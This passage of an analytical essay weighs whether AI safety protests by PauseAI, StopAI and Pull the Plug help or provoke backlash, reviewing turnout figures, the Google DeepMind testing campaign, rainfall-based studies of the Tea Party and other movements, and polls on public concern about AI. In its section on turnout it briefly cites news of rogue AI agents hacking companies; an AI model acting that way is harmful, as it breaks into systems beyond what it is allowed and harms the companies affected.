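# Do street protests help the AI safety movement or provoke backlash?

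## The AI safety protests and what can be traced to them

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, campaigners and policy staff who want to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. For years its members worked mostly out of public view, inside the AI companies, in government and in think tanks. Since 2023 some of them have also held marches and pickets outside company offices and, more rarely, gone on hunger strike or blocked doors. Members disagree about whether these protests help.

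Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. A pause is a halt, usually by law or treaty, to training more powerful AI systems until their makers can show that the systems are safe.

### The groups

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 from a Discord server, and it is now a federation of more than fifteen national groups. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore directs, is a separate organisation with the same central demand. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. StopAI's activists, by contrast, use civil disobedience, openly breaking the law without violence as a form of protest.

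Pull the Plug, founded in the UK in late 2025, is newer and has different concerns. Its founders are Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. The group's home page, *Let People Control AI*, focuses on harms AI already causes: misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and the spread of data centres. Its main demand, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, is for legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Someone who marches with Pull the Plug over data centres may have no view on extinction, which makes it harder to count supporters of a pause.

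### Five routes from a protest to a result

A protest could affect AI policy in at least five ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most obvious way a protest could work is by changing how people who see it or read about it view AI or vote. But it could also work without changing anyone's opinion, by raising salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act. A voter who favours regulating AI but has never chosen a candidate on that basis gives a legislator little political cover for supporting regulation. If a protest moves AI up that voter's list of priorities, the legislator gains some cover, even though a poll on AI regulation would show no change.

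Protesters can also pressure a company directly instead of appealing to voters, hoping executives will make a concession to end the embarrassment or calm their staff. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that companies respond to people "coming every day, by actually being annoying".

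A march may change the people who attend it more than anyone else, and some of them go on to start a local group or write to their representatives. This recruitment effect would be slow and hard to see in a survey of the general public.

The last route depends on contrast with a radical flank, the part of a movement that uses more confrontational tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. A radical flank may make the moderates look reasonable, but it may also discredit them. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, told Transformer that radicals can raise a topic so that "all boats rise", but that violence in particular can bring the whole movement down. The label is relative, since PauseAI is radical compared with a think tank that asks for safety testing but moderate compared with StopAI.

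Any of these effects could instead be negative. A march might alienate voters, make executives more resistant or scare away the researchers whose credibility the movement relies on. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular campaign will lead the public to associate reasonable organisations with people it regards as crackpots.

### PauseAI's own case

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, and Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, argued in 2026 that a legislator can hear an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believe it, and still do nothing, because none of her voters has raised the subject and acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government is courting. They say they encountered this problem at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them and asked for more public support.

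So they think the cause lacks a constituency, meaning voters whom politicians can see and count, rather than better arguments. A protest makes some of that constituency visible. They take their standard from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements get political leaders' attention through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They also think the organisation has to exist before a crisis, because an AI disaster might briefly make governments willing to agree to a pause, and by then it would be too late to start recruiting.

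Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, expects new supporters to come from people who become worried as AI improves. He pictures the amount of evidence each person needs before worrying about superhuman AI as a bell curve across the population. As AI improves, more people cross their threshold whether or not PauseAI does anything. Miller therefore sees his group's job for now as giving worried people something to do, rather than persuading the public. A study of whether bystanders changed their minds after a march would test an effect on which PauseAI UK places little weight.

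Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, goes further. Replying to a review of studies that was fairly favourable to protests, she wrote that she would not have taken it much to heart if the studies had found little effect or a huge one, and that such evidence should "only tweak" her model. She admitted that this looks bad, but argued that history offers too few cases for researchers to control the relevant variables and that studies define the aims of protest too narrowly. She sees protest as a form of persuasion and a sign of commitment, which is convincing because getting people to turn up is so hard.

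This argument has some merit, since nobody demands a controlled trial before writing an op-ed. But if the studies can't count as evidence against protest, they can't count as evidence for it either, and other supporters cite them as support. Elmore's point about commitment is also in tension with Tilly's point about numbers. If turning up is hard, few people do it, and a legislator who sees thirty committed protesters also sees how small the group is.

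PauseAI and PauseAI UK are short of money in any case. Fournes and da Rui wrote their case as a funding appeal. They said PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and would run out of money in October 2026. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, they said, and about $1 million to carry out their growth plan. They also described what they could do with $3.5 million. PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year to run, made its own appeal because the international body could fund it only until the middle of 2026. It was still organising marches in November. For comparison, Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

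### How many people turn up

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, according to Miller, who was one of them (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen.

Turnout jumped on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in King's Cross. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly that followed. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer who was there wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). About 300 is the safer figure, because it comes from both a reporter who was there and an organiser who had reason to give a higher one. Miller reports that the two groups came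 in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 people were there to ask for a pause.

Protests have not grown like this in San Francisco, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters. A march there in March 2026 under the name Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In September, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) counted about two dozen people at Salesforce's annual conference. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate, civil rights and union organisers had launched in August, held "Freeze AI Now" rallies across 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, where some of the signs were about water and data centres.

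In London, PauseAI UK held what it called its largest rally on 21 November, walking from the BBC to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, put the crowd in the hundreds, while *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put it at close to a thousand. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a march along the same route. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported hundreds of marchers and repeated the figure of 1,000 for the November rally. Mills writes for a small AI news site, so neither number is very reliable. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a Telugu-language report, described the December march as huge.

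Miller has said that attendance at his group's protests doubles roughly every seven months. From 300 in February, that rate would give about 700 by late November, which is consistent with "hundreds" and a little short of a thousand. The claim holds up for London so far, but that doesn't show that the protests themselves produced the growth. In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, and Foot traced the surge to news stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and to a warning of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Few of these recruits marched. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, a rally of 1,000 two months later is one in twenty.

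### Outputs and outcomes

Turnout, press coverage, new volunteers and meetings with legislators are outputs, which a campaign produces along the way. Outcomes are laws, treaties or changes in how companies train, test or release their models.

PauseAI has produced many outputs for its budget. Its organisers report coverage of the February march in MIT Technology Review and other outlets, around 200 volunteer applications a month, eight MEPs at the Brussels conference, and briefings for more than 40 members of the German Bundestag. These are the group's own figures, and they do not always show how much contact took place. For example, PauseAI UK lists a film screening in Parliament among its achievements, but one reader recalled Miller saying that only one or two MPs had come. Much of the list also had little to do with street protest. PauseAI reached legislators through conferences, briefings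 and an email tool, all of which a group that had never marched could have used.

### The Google DeepMind campaign

PauseAI UK's 2025 campaign over Google DeepMind's testing commitments is the best candidate for a protest that led to an outcome. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises to assess powerful models for severe risks and to disclose what role outside bodies, such as government institutes, play in the process. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, then published a short one some weeks later. PauseAI regarded this as a broken promise and protested outside DeepMind's London office that June.

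In August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. The group asked Google to say what it counts as deploying a model, commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and name the outside bodies that test each release. PauseAI UK counted 63 British politicians among the signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. Google told TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. TIME established that the institute did not have access to the model before its release. Both statements can be true, because the dispute was partly about when testing took place.

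A couple of months later, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. This was a real change in the area of the complaint, soon after it was made, and few protest groups can point to anything as specific. But it is a single before-and-after comparison. Journalists had criticised the missing safety report in the spring, before the June protest, and the institute had its own reasons to want earlier access. The change also does not quite match the letter, which was mainly about what Google publishes. If the campaign did influence Google, the 63 politicians and the story in TIME probably mattered more than the few dozen people on the pavement. That would be stronger evidence for having a protest group than for protesting.

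### Why policy is hard to credit to protest

Larger changes are even harder to trace to the protests. Governments first acted on AI when almost no one was protesting. Transformer credits work by insiders for President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the UK institute and the safety provisions of the EU's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. PauseAI's organisers could fairly argue that these policies were vulnerable because they lacked organised public support, but the change of president explains the American reversal equally well.

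The events of September 2026 show most clearly how hard it is to trace political pressure to protests. An Anthropic researcher warned publicly that the chance of human extinction within a decade was more than 10 per cent. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that by 12 September more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back international safeguards on superintelligence. PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street three days later, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to the same warning. The warning probably caused both the protest and the political pressure, so the fact that they came in the same month does not show that one caused the other. Some of the parliamentarians may have known the issue from PauseAI's earlier lobbying, but the sequence of events does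 not show whether they did.

Company statements are also hard to trace to the protests. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, which is close to what the February marchers wanted chief executives to say. Protesters had stood outside its office in March. But the company had also heard the argument from its own researchers, who were among the people giving the warnings. Timing alone is not enough to credit protest with the AI laws that American states have passed since 2025 either, because lobbyists, researchers and the companies were all trying to influence the same legislators.

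Less can be traced to the protests in Britain. The coalition behind the February march asked the government for binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). CiudadCCS reported that the country still had no law specific to AI in mid-October, according to the House of Commons Library. If Parliament passes one, its Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has called for an AI law and an independent regulator, could also claim some of the credit.

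To do better than this, a researcher would need to know what happened in similar places where nobody marched. The AI protests are too few and too small to allow that comparison. Larger movements have allowed it, sometimes because rain kept people from marching in some places.

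## What studies of other movements show

Much of the research that supporters of AI protest cite appears in a 2022 literature review by James Ozden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, which Ozden founded after working in Extinction Rebellion. In *How effective are protests?*, Ozden argued that protest movements are underfunded and recalled that Extinction Rebellion had once run out of money and lost 200 paid volunteers. Social Change Lab began with climate change and animal welfare. In *Initial research on social movements & protest*, Ozden and Glover (2022) listed existential risks among other causes where protest might play a role, but called that part of their work more speculative.

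### Social Change Lab's review

Ozden and Glover rated their confidence in each finding by counting the sound studies that supported it. They rated it strong if there were seven or more, medium if there were three to six, and low if there were two or fewer or the evidence was mixed.

Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* expresses strong confidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects. It estimates, with medium confidence, that they can shift votes by 2 to 5 per cent and public opinion by up to 10 per cent. It expresses low confidence that protests change policy or that their effects last. The review attributes the mixed results on policy to context, such as a country's political structures and existing public opinion.

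Ozden and Glover deliberately studied unusually influential movements, mostly with at least 1,000 active participants, and they believe that most protest movements achieve little. Ozden has said that almost nobody has studied small protests. The review's figures therefore show what a successful movement might achieve and are a poor forecast for an ordinary march.

In one experiment in the review, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian MPs news reports about protests. MPs who saw them rated the issue as more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to say they would act. Ozden puts the shift at about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. These are stated intentions, which the MPs may not act on.

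When Social Change Lab posted its findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, one commenter objected to the methods. He wrote that counting supportive studies is a bad way to grade evidence, because enough studies of a useless tactic will produce some positive results by chance. He also distrusted the group's polls of the British public before and after disruptive climate protests, which had found no backlash. He said people who have just seen a protest may give the answer they think is expected, which could hide a loss of support.

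Ozden replied that he and Glover had looked for studies on both sides and should have reported the share that were positive. Of five sound studies on voting, four found a clear effect and the fifth found one only in some places. He thought five false positives in a row were extremely unlikely. That is true only if researchers publish null results as readily as positive ones and the methods behind the five results were valid. He also said that poll respondents faced little social pressure to sound favourable, since only 18 per cent supported the protesters, and that the review gave the polls its lowest weight. The commenter then raised his opinion of parts of the work, but still considered the polls unreliable and the conclusions overconfident.

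### Why researchers use rain

If the Republican vote rises most in the counties with the biggest conservative rallies, the rallies may have won votes, or those counties may already have been moving to the right. That shift would produce bigger rallies and more Republican votes even if the rallies had no effect. Researchers can adjust for income, race and past elections, but not for enthusiasm that nobody measured.

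A natural experiment gets around this by using a chance event instead of random assignment. In the rainfall method, researchers compare places where unexpected rain kept protesters at home with places that stayed dry. The rain has to be unexpected because wet regions may differ politically from dry ones. Among places with the same usual chance of rain in that week of the year, where it rains on a given day is close to random.

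In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues applied the method to the Tea Party, the American conservative movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes. An estimated 440,000 to 810,000 people took part. The data covered 2,758 counties, 588 of which had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day.

"Do Political Protests Matter?" compares counties where it rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies in April 2009 with similar counties that stayed dry. On average 0.16 per cent of a county's population attended a rally, and rain lowered that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. In the House of Representatives elections of November 2010, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points lower in the rainy counties, against an average of about 15 per cent. The Democratic vote hardly differed,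 which suggests that the rallies mostly added Republican votes from people who would otherwise not have voted.

Dividing the second result by the first (1.04 / 0.082) gives a little more than 12 Republican votes per protester. This step requires the extra assumption that rain affected the election only by reducing the number of protesters. Rain may also have made the rallies duller for those who came, or kept reporters away. If so, the figure of 12 includes effects that weren't due to crowd size, but the 1.04 points would still be a fair measure of the effect of a dry rally.

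### Testing the method on days without a protest

Rain falls on whole regions at once, so 2,758 counties provide much less information than 2,758 independent observations would. One storm over a part of the country that happened to be turning against the Republicans could produce the same result. A placebo test checks for this by repeating the analysis on dates without protests, when any effect it finds must be false.

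Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rainfall on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. If the rallies mattered, rain on the real date should predict the 2010 vote better than rain on nearly all the others. For the Republican share of the vote, 3.7 per cent of these placebo dates gave a more negative result than the real one, and 9.1 per cent gave a larger result in either direction. The real date therefore stands out, but less than it does in the ordinary statistical test, where the result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

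The evidence is stronger when the outcomes are combined. The researchers averaged the effects on votes, opinions, donations, later rallies and voting in Congress, and none of the 627 dates produced an average as negative as that of the actual rally date. Rain in April 2009 also did not predict the results of the 2008 elections, which is what we would expect if the rain had its effect through the rallies.

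Those other outcomes show how a single day could still matter 19 months later. Dry counties had about 13 per cent more local Tea Party organisers, and their rallies the following April were roughly twice as large. Strong support for the movement was about 6 points higher in dry districts, and their representatives cast about one more conservative vote in Congress in 2010. Newspaper coverage differed between dry and rainy counties only on the day of the rallies and on a few later occasions. Madestam and colleagues think the effect spread mainly through local groups whose members had met at the rallies. That is closer to the recruitment route PauseAI's organisers favour than to the idea that a march persuades passers-by.

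### Earth Day and the Women's March

*Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) followed a protest for much longer. Between 20 and 25 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. The researchers compared places by rainfall that day, using surveys from 1977 to 1993 that asked whether the country spent too much or too little on the environment. People from places with bad weather on Earth Day were less supportive of spending, but the result is solid only for those who were under 20 in 1970, because the effect across all ages disappeared when the researchers added more controls. For the younger group, an extra millimetre of rain made about as much difference to their later views as being a year older.

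Rain on Earth Day, 22 April, predicted these views, while rain on the surrounding days generally did not, which is good evidence that the event was responsible. Places with more rain on Earth Day also had more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades, and a higher share of babies born there in the 1980s had congenital abnormalities. The carbon monoxide result is less convincing because the researchers tested several pollutants and found an effect on only one, though they had expected this because the others drift in from far away.

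Earth Day is also an odd model for a protest because schools and colleges ran much of it, and many of the events were lessons, litter collections and tree plantings. There are no good local attendance figures, so Hungerman and Moorthy could not estimate an effect per participant like the one Madestam and colleagues reported.

The rainfall method did not work for the Women's March, the demonstrations held across the United States on 21 January 2017, because rain did not predict how many people turned up. The economists who studied the march instead used a statistical procedure to choose the combination of weather measures that best predicted attendance. They estimated that an extra 1 per cent of the population marching raised the vote share of women and other under-represented candidates in the 2018 House elections by 12.7 points, and that it also raised voter turnout. The result may be right,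 but a procedure that searches through many weather measures is more likely to find a pattern by chance than a simple comparison of wet and dry counties.

### Black Lives Matter and the 1960s

The protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 were among the largest on record. In *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall to study their effect on that year's presidential election and found that they helped the Democrats after an early conservative backlash.

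However, their rainfall analysis failed most of its placebo tests. They tried nine two-week periods in which the protests had not taken place, and six gave statistically significant effects. The fortnight beginning on 29 April, about a month before the protests, gave an effect nearly as large as the one for the protest period. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that a wet June often follows a wet April, so April's rain is partly a proxy for June's. That may explain some of the result, but the analysis can't show that the protests changed the vote if it finds a similar effect for rain that fell a month before they began.

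They also compared how the vote changed in counties with and without protests, and found a Democratic gain of 1.2 to 1.8 points, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*. This method avoids the problem with the weather, but it assumes that voting in both sets of counties would have followed similar trends without the protests, as PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* explains. If the counties with protests were already moving towards the Democrats faster than the rest, the estimate is too high.

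Omar Wasow's 2020 study of civil rights protests in the 1960s is the main evidence that violence backfires. Using rainfall to estimate the effect, he found that violent protests cost the Democrats about 5.6 points among white voters, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true loss could be under 1 point or over 10. Wasow also found that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats, but he based this on a comparison of counties that had protests with similar counties that did not. Ozden and Glover wrote that this comparison mimics an experiment, which overstates its strength, because protesters may have been more active in places that were already turning Democratic.

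### Studies that found little or nothing

The best evidence against large effects comes from *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), a working paper by the economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons. They tracked Twitter posts, Google searches and frequent opinion surveys before and after several recent American protest movements began, and compared areas with more and less protest. The movements set off a great deal of online activity, but Gethin and Pons found no effect on opinions or voting, except from the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. They call these null effects precise, meaning they had enough data to rule out all but small changes.

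This does not flatly contradict the Tea Party study. Gethin and Pons measured opinion around the time each movement began, while Madestam and colleagues measured an election more than a year later, after local groups had time to grow. Gethin and Pons also lacked a source of chance variation like the rain in the Tea Party study. Still, their study covers many movements, including ones that failed, and gives serious reason to doubt that a march will change public opinion within weeks.

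The evidence from Europe is weaker. Bremer and colleagues studied protests and elections in 30 European countries and found no overall link between protest and losses for governing parties. They did find a link in Western Europe that depended on economic hardship, but a result that appears only in a subgroup is often a fluke. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a more favourable study, which found that each additional Fridays for Future school strike raised the Green Party's vote share by roughly 0.5 per cent. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has a stake in the answer.

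### Dickens's re-analysis

In 2025 Michael Dickens, a writer in the effective altruism community, re-examined the evidence in Social Change Lab's review, added the Earth Day and Women's March studies, and relied only on natural experiments. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. But he still excluded the Black Lives Matter result because of the failed placebo tests, and he criticised Ozden and Glover for treating correlations as causes, though he thought most of their overall grades were fair.

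He could calculate a change in vote share per protester for only two of the studies. For each 1 per cent of the population protesting, the change was 18.81 percentage points in the Tea Party study and 9.62 in the Women's March study, where he used a cautious estimate. The pooled estimate of 11.95 points is statistically significant, but it rests on only two studies and averages the Republican vote after the Tea Party protests with the vote for women candidates after the Women's March.

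Dickens then tested how unpublished null results would change the estimate. For each real study, he added an imaginary one of equal precision with an effect of zero. The pooled figure fell to 6.43 points and was no longer statistically significant. He calls this test deliberately conservative, and assuming one unpublished null result for every published positive one is harsh. But since 2024, Gethin and Pons have reported actual null results, though with a different method.

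His other averages suggest that protests affect votes more than opinions. Across the Tea Party and Earth Day studies, the pooled effect on public support for the protesters' goals was positive but not statistically significant, even before he added imaginary studies.

The 2022 working paper by Klein Teeselink and Melios found that standard methods overstated the effect of the Black Lives Matter protests threefold, because neighbouring counties tend to vote alike. In a later version, they corrected for this and put the local effect at 3.3 points for each 1 per cent of the population protesting. Without the correction it was 11.9, almost exactly Dickens's average. Dickens objects that the correction removes real influence on neighbouring counties along with the statistical noise. His objection is reasonable, but nobody knows how much of the gap between the two estimates is real influence.

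Dickens was 90 per cent confident that protests work in some contexts. That is reasonable if it means that some large, peaceful protests have moved some votes, and the Tea Party study alone is substantial evidence for this. That claim is much weaker than the claim that the next protest will work or be worth the money.

### What a thousand marchers would be worth

In a city of nine million, roughly the size of London, a march of 1,000 people, the higher estimate for PauseAI UK's November rally, would involve 0.011 per cent of the population. Multiplying that percentage by Dickens's figure of 11.95 gives a shift in vote share of about 0.13 points. If three million people voted, that would be around 4,000 votes, or four per marcher. With the lower figure of 6.43, the shift is 0.07 points.

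An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not detect this effect, because its margin of error is about 3 points either way, more than 20 times the effect. A pollster would need around two million respondents in each poll to have a good chance of seeing a change of 0.13 points between one and the next. So the lack of a visible change in the polls after a march is not evidence that the march failed, and a jump of several points almost certainly reflects something other than the march.

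The 0.13 figure is doubtful because it assumes that the effect shrinks in proportion to the crowd. As a share of the local population, the London march would be about 14 times smaller than the average Tea Party turnout. It may be too small for newspapers to cover or for enough people to meet and start a local group, in which case the true figure is close to zero. Where the Tea Party held a rally, the average crowd was 815, not far from 1,000, but it gathered in a much smaller place and on the same day as hundreds of others. Some of the measured effect may have come from being part of a national event.

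The calculation also depends on voters having a candidate who supports the movement's cause. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican, and the Women's March study counted votes for candidates on the ballot. A Londoner persuaded by a march to support a pause in AI development has no such obvious choice, so her vote might not change.

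## Whether those findings apply to AI risk

Most Americans already believe AI needs more regulation, so a march would not need to persuade them of it. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted in June and July. Of those surveyed, 68 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22 per cent "about the right amount" and 8 per cent "too much". Even among Republicans, 58 per cent said "too little".

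### Agreement without priority

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, got more lopsided answers when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents chose between pairs of policies, and 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, while 8 per cent preferred no regulation. The wording probably increased support for standards, because that option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the other left all the responsibility with users. Annenberg's plainer question is a better guide to how many people want more regulation.

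The institute's poll is more informative about a pause. Voters preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 per cent to 21, though they preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63 to 17. Yet 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it is controllable, which is close to what PauseAI wants. People tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, so 82 per cent is probably too high. Still, a pause seems much more popular when presented as a condition companies must meet than as a ban.

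None of these answers shows how much people care. Pollsters usually measure that by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, and in one 2023 survey fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans named AI. AI has been in the news far more since then. The measure is also crude, because Medicare and Social Security scored below 0.5 per cent too, and few American politicians would dare to cut either. When a British survey asked people to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, about 9 per cent mentioned AI and 58 per cent mentioned climate change.

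Both surveys predate the warnings of September 2026, and AI may have become more salient since then. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 UK adults, concludes that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. But people answering a survey about AI are already thinking about AI, so their answers are poor evidence of whether they would think about it when voting.

American voters also see less difference between the parties on AI than on other issues. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24 per cent answered "about the same", the highest share for any area, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was the narrowest. A voter who wants more AI regulation but sees no difference between the candidates on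 it has no reason to change her vote over the issue.

If most people agree but few act, protesters have little to gain from changing opinions and much more to gain from making the issue more salient. The Tea Party study is encouraging because those rallies seem to have brought out sympathisers who would otherwise have stayed at home. In a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, Social Change Lab described AI safety's problem as a mobilisation gap between the number of people who say they are concerned and the number who act. It asked for $52,750 to study how campaigners might close the gap.

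### Which harms move people to act

The main result comes from an experiment in March 2026, in which Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. The lab had registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job loss, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction, which came last.

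The index appears to score the harms relative to one another, since the top harm scores exactly 100. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers would act, or that reading about extinction put people off. The gap between 14 and 100 could represent a modest number of people.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing a petition at the end of an online study takes much less effort than joining a march.

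In Social Change Lab's study, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was happening now and when it affected others, especially those they felt responsible for. The researchers could randomise what people read but not how angry it made them, so the angrier readers may already have been more inclined to act.

A later trial suggests another possible reason for extinction's low score. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on 3,493 UK adults. Only the message that protest works increased the share of people who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by 2 percentage points, but it did least to change attitudes. An extinction message might therefore do better with a believable account of how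 protest could help than with fear alone, though the trial did not cover AI.

Social Change Lab found a gap between concern and action for AI as well. Autonomous weapons did most to make people see AI as a threat, but environmental harms did most to make them willing to act. Campaigners who want people to join a march should therefore probably talk about the environment, even if talking about weapons would make more people fear AI.

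Extinction also came last in an earlier message test on 1,063 people, run by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State. Their report, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), found that extinction did worst in every demographic group and that jobs and children did best. It suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in a story in which everyone dies, but a ranking of themes can't show which of these explanations is right. Jobs came near the top in this test but well behind the environment in the other, so there is better evidence that extinction is the weakest message than that any particular harm is the strongest.

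Both tests measured the average person's response, but PauseAI can recruit protesters without persuading the average person. The message that does worst across the population could still be the best one for the few people who already worry enough about extinction to attend a protest, and Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK says he is looking for those people. The tests matter more for the constituency of voters that PauseAI's leaders hope to build.

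Talking about extinction doesn't seem to distract people from other harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment on more than 10,000 people in which stories about future catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, but present harms still worried people more. A movement that leads with extinction is more likely to miss potential recruits than to draw attention away from present harms.

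Leading with nearer harms has its own drawback. A reader of Transformer objected to an article arguing that the movement should put the people most affected by AI at its centre. The reader argued that extinction would affect everyone equally and that unemployment is a problem of governance rather than safety. This objection is too dismissive of nearer harms as a way to recruit people, but there is a real difficulty. Someone who joins a march over her job might be satisfied by better unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

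### Why data centres are easier to fight

Campaigns against data centres show how much people will do about AI when the harm is local. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against them, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Opponents stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures ended a project. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

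The essay contrasts the Pennsylvania petition with the 300 people at the February march in London. That comparison is unfair to the marchers, because signing a petition is much easier than marching. The dollar figures also include projects that were only delayed, and a developer who loses in one county can try the next. But even after making large allowances for these problems, this record far exceeds anything the AI safety protests have achieved.

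Someone who lives near a proposed data centre can picture the noise, the water use and the higher electricity bill. She usually knows which local officials will decide, and they may need her vote. If the developer gives up, she can see that she has won. Someone who fears extinction has no such official to lobby, and a pause by one company or country might let another take the lead. Even if the movement succeeded, nobody could show that it had prevented a catastrophe.

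Opposition to data centres might still help AI safety if it made people want stricter rules for AI in general, but so far it hasn't done so. Between Annenberg's surveys of February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share who wanted more regulation of AI went only from 65 to 68 per cent, within the margin of error, and the share who expected AI to harm the country did not rise. Four months is a short time, but this is some evidence against the hope that local grievances will lead people to concern about AI in general.

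Many opponents would also accept a data centre with better rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 per cent chose a local ban when the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, but 38 per cent did when the alternative came with safeguards. That may help campaigners for safety standards, but it is less promising for anyone who hopes to persuade these opponents to support a pause.

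In *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, the campaign strategist Chris Rose (2026) wants to join the causes directly. He argues that a moratorium on building data centres would put into effect the pause that AI leaders were discussing in September, and would give governments time to write rules. A moratorium would slow the companies down, but they could keep training models in their existing data centres and build new ones in other countries.

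### Leicht's case against a movement

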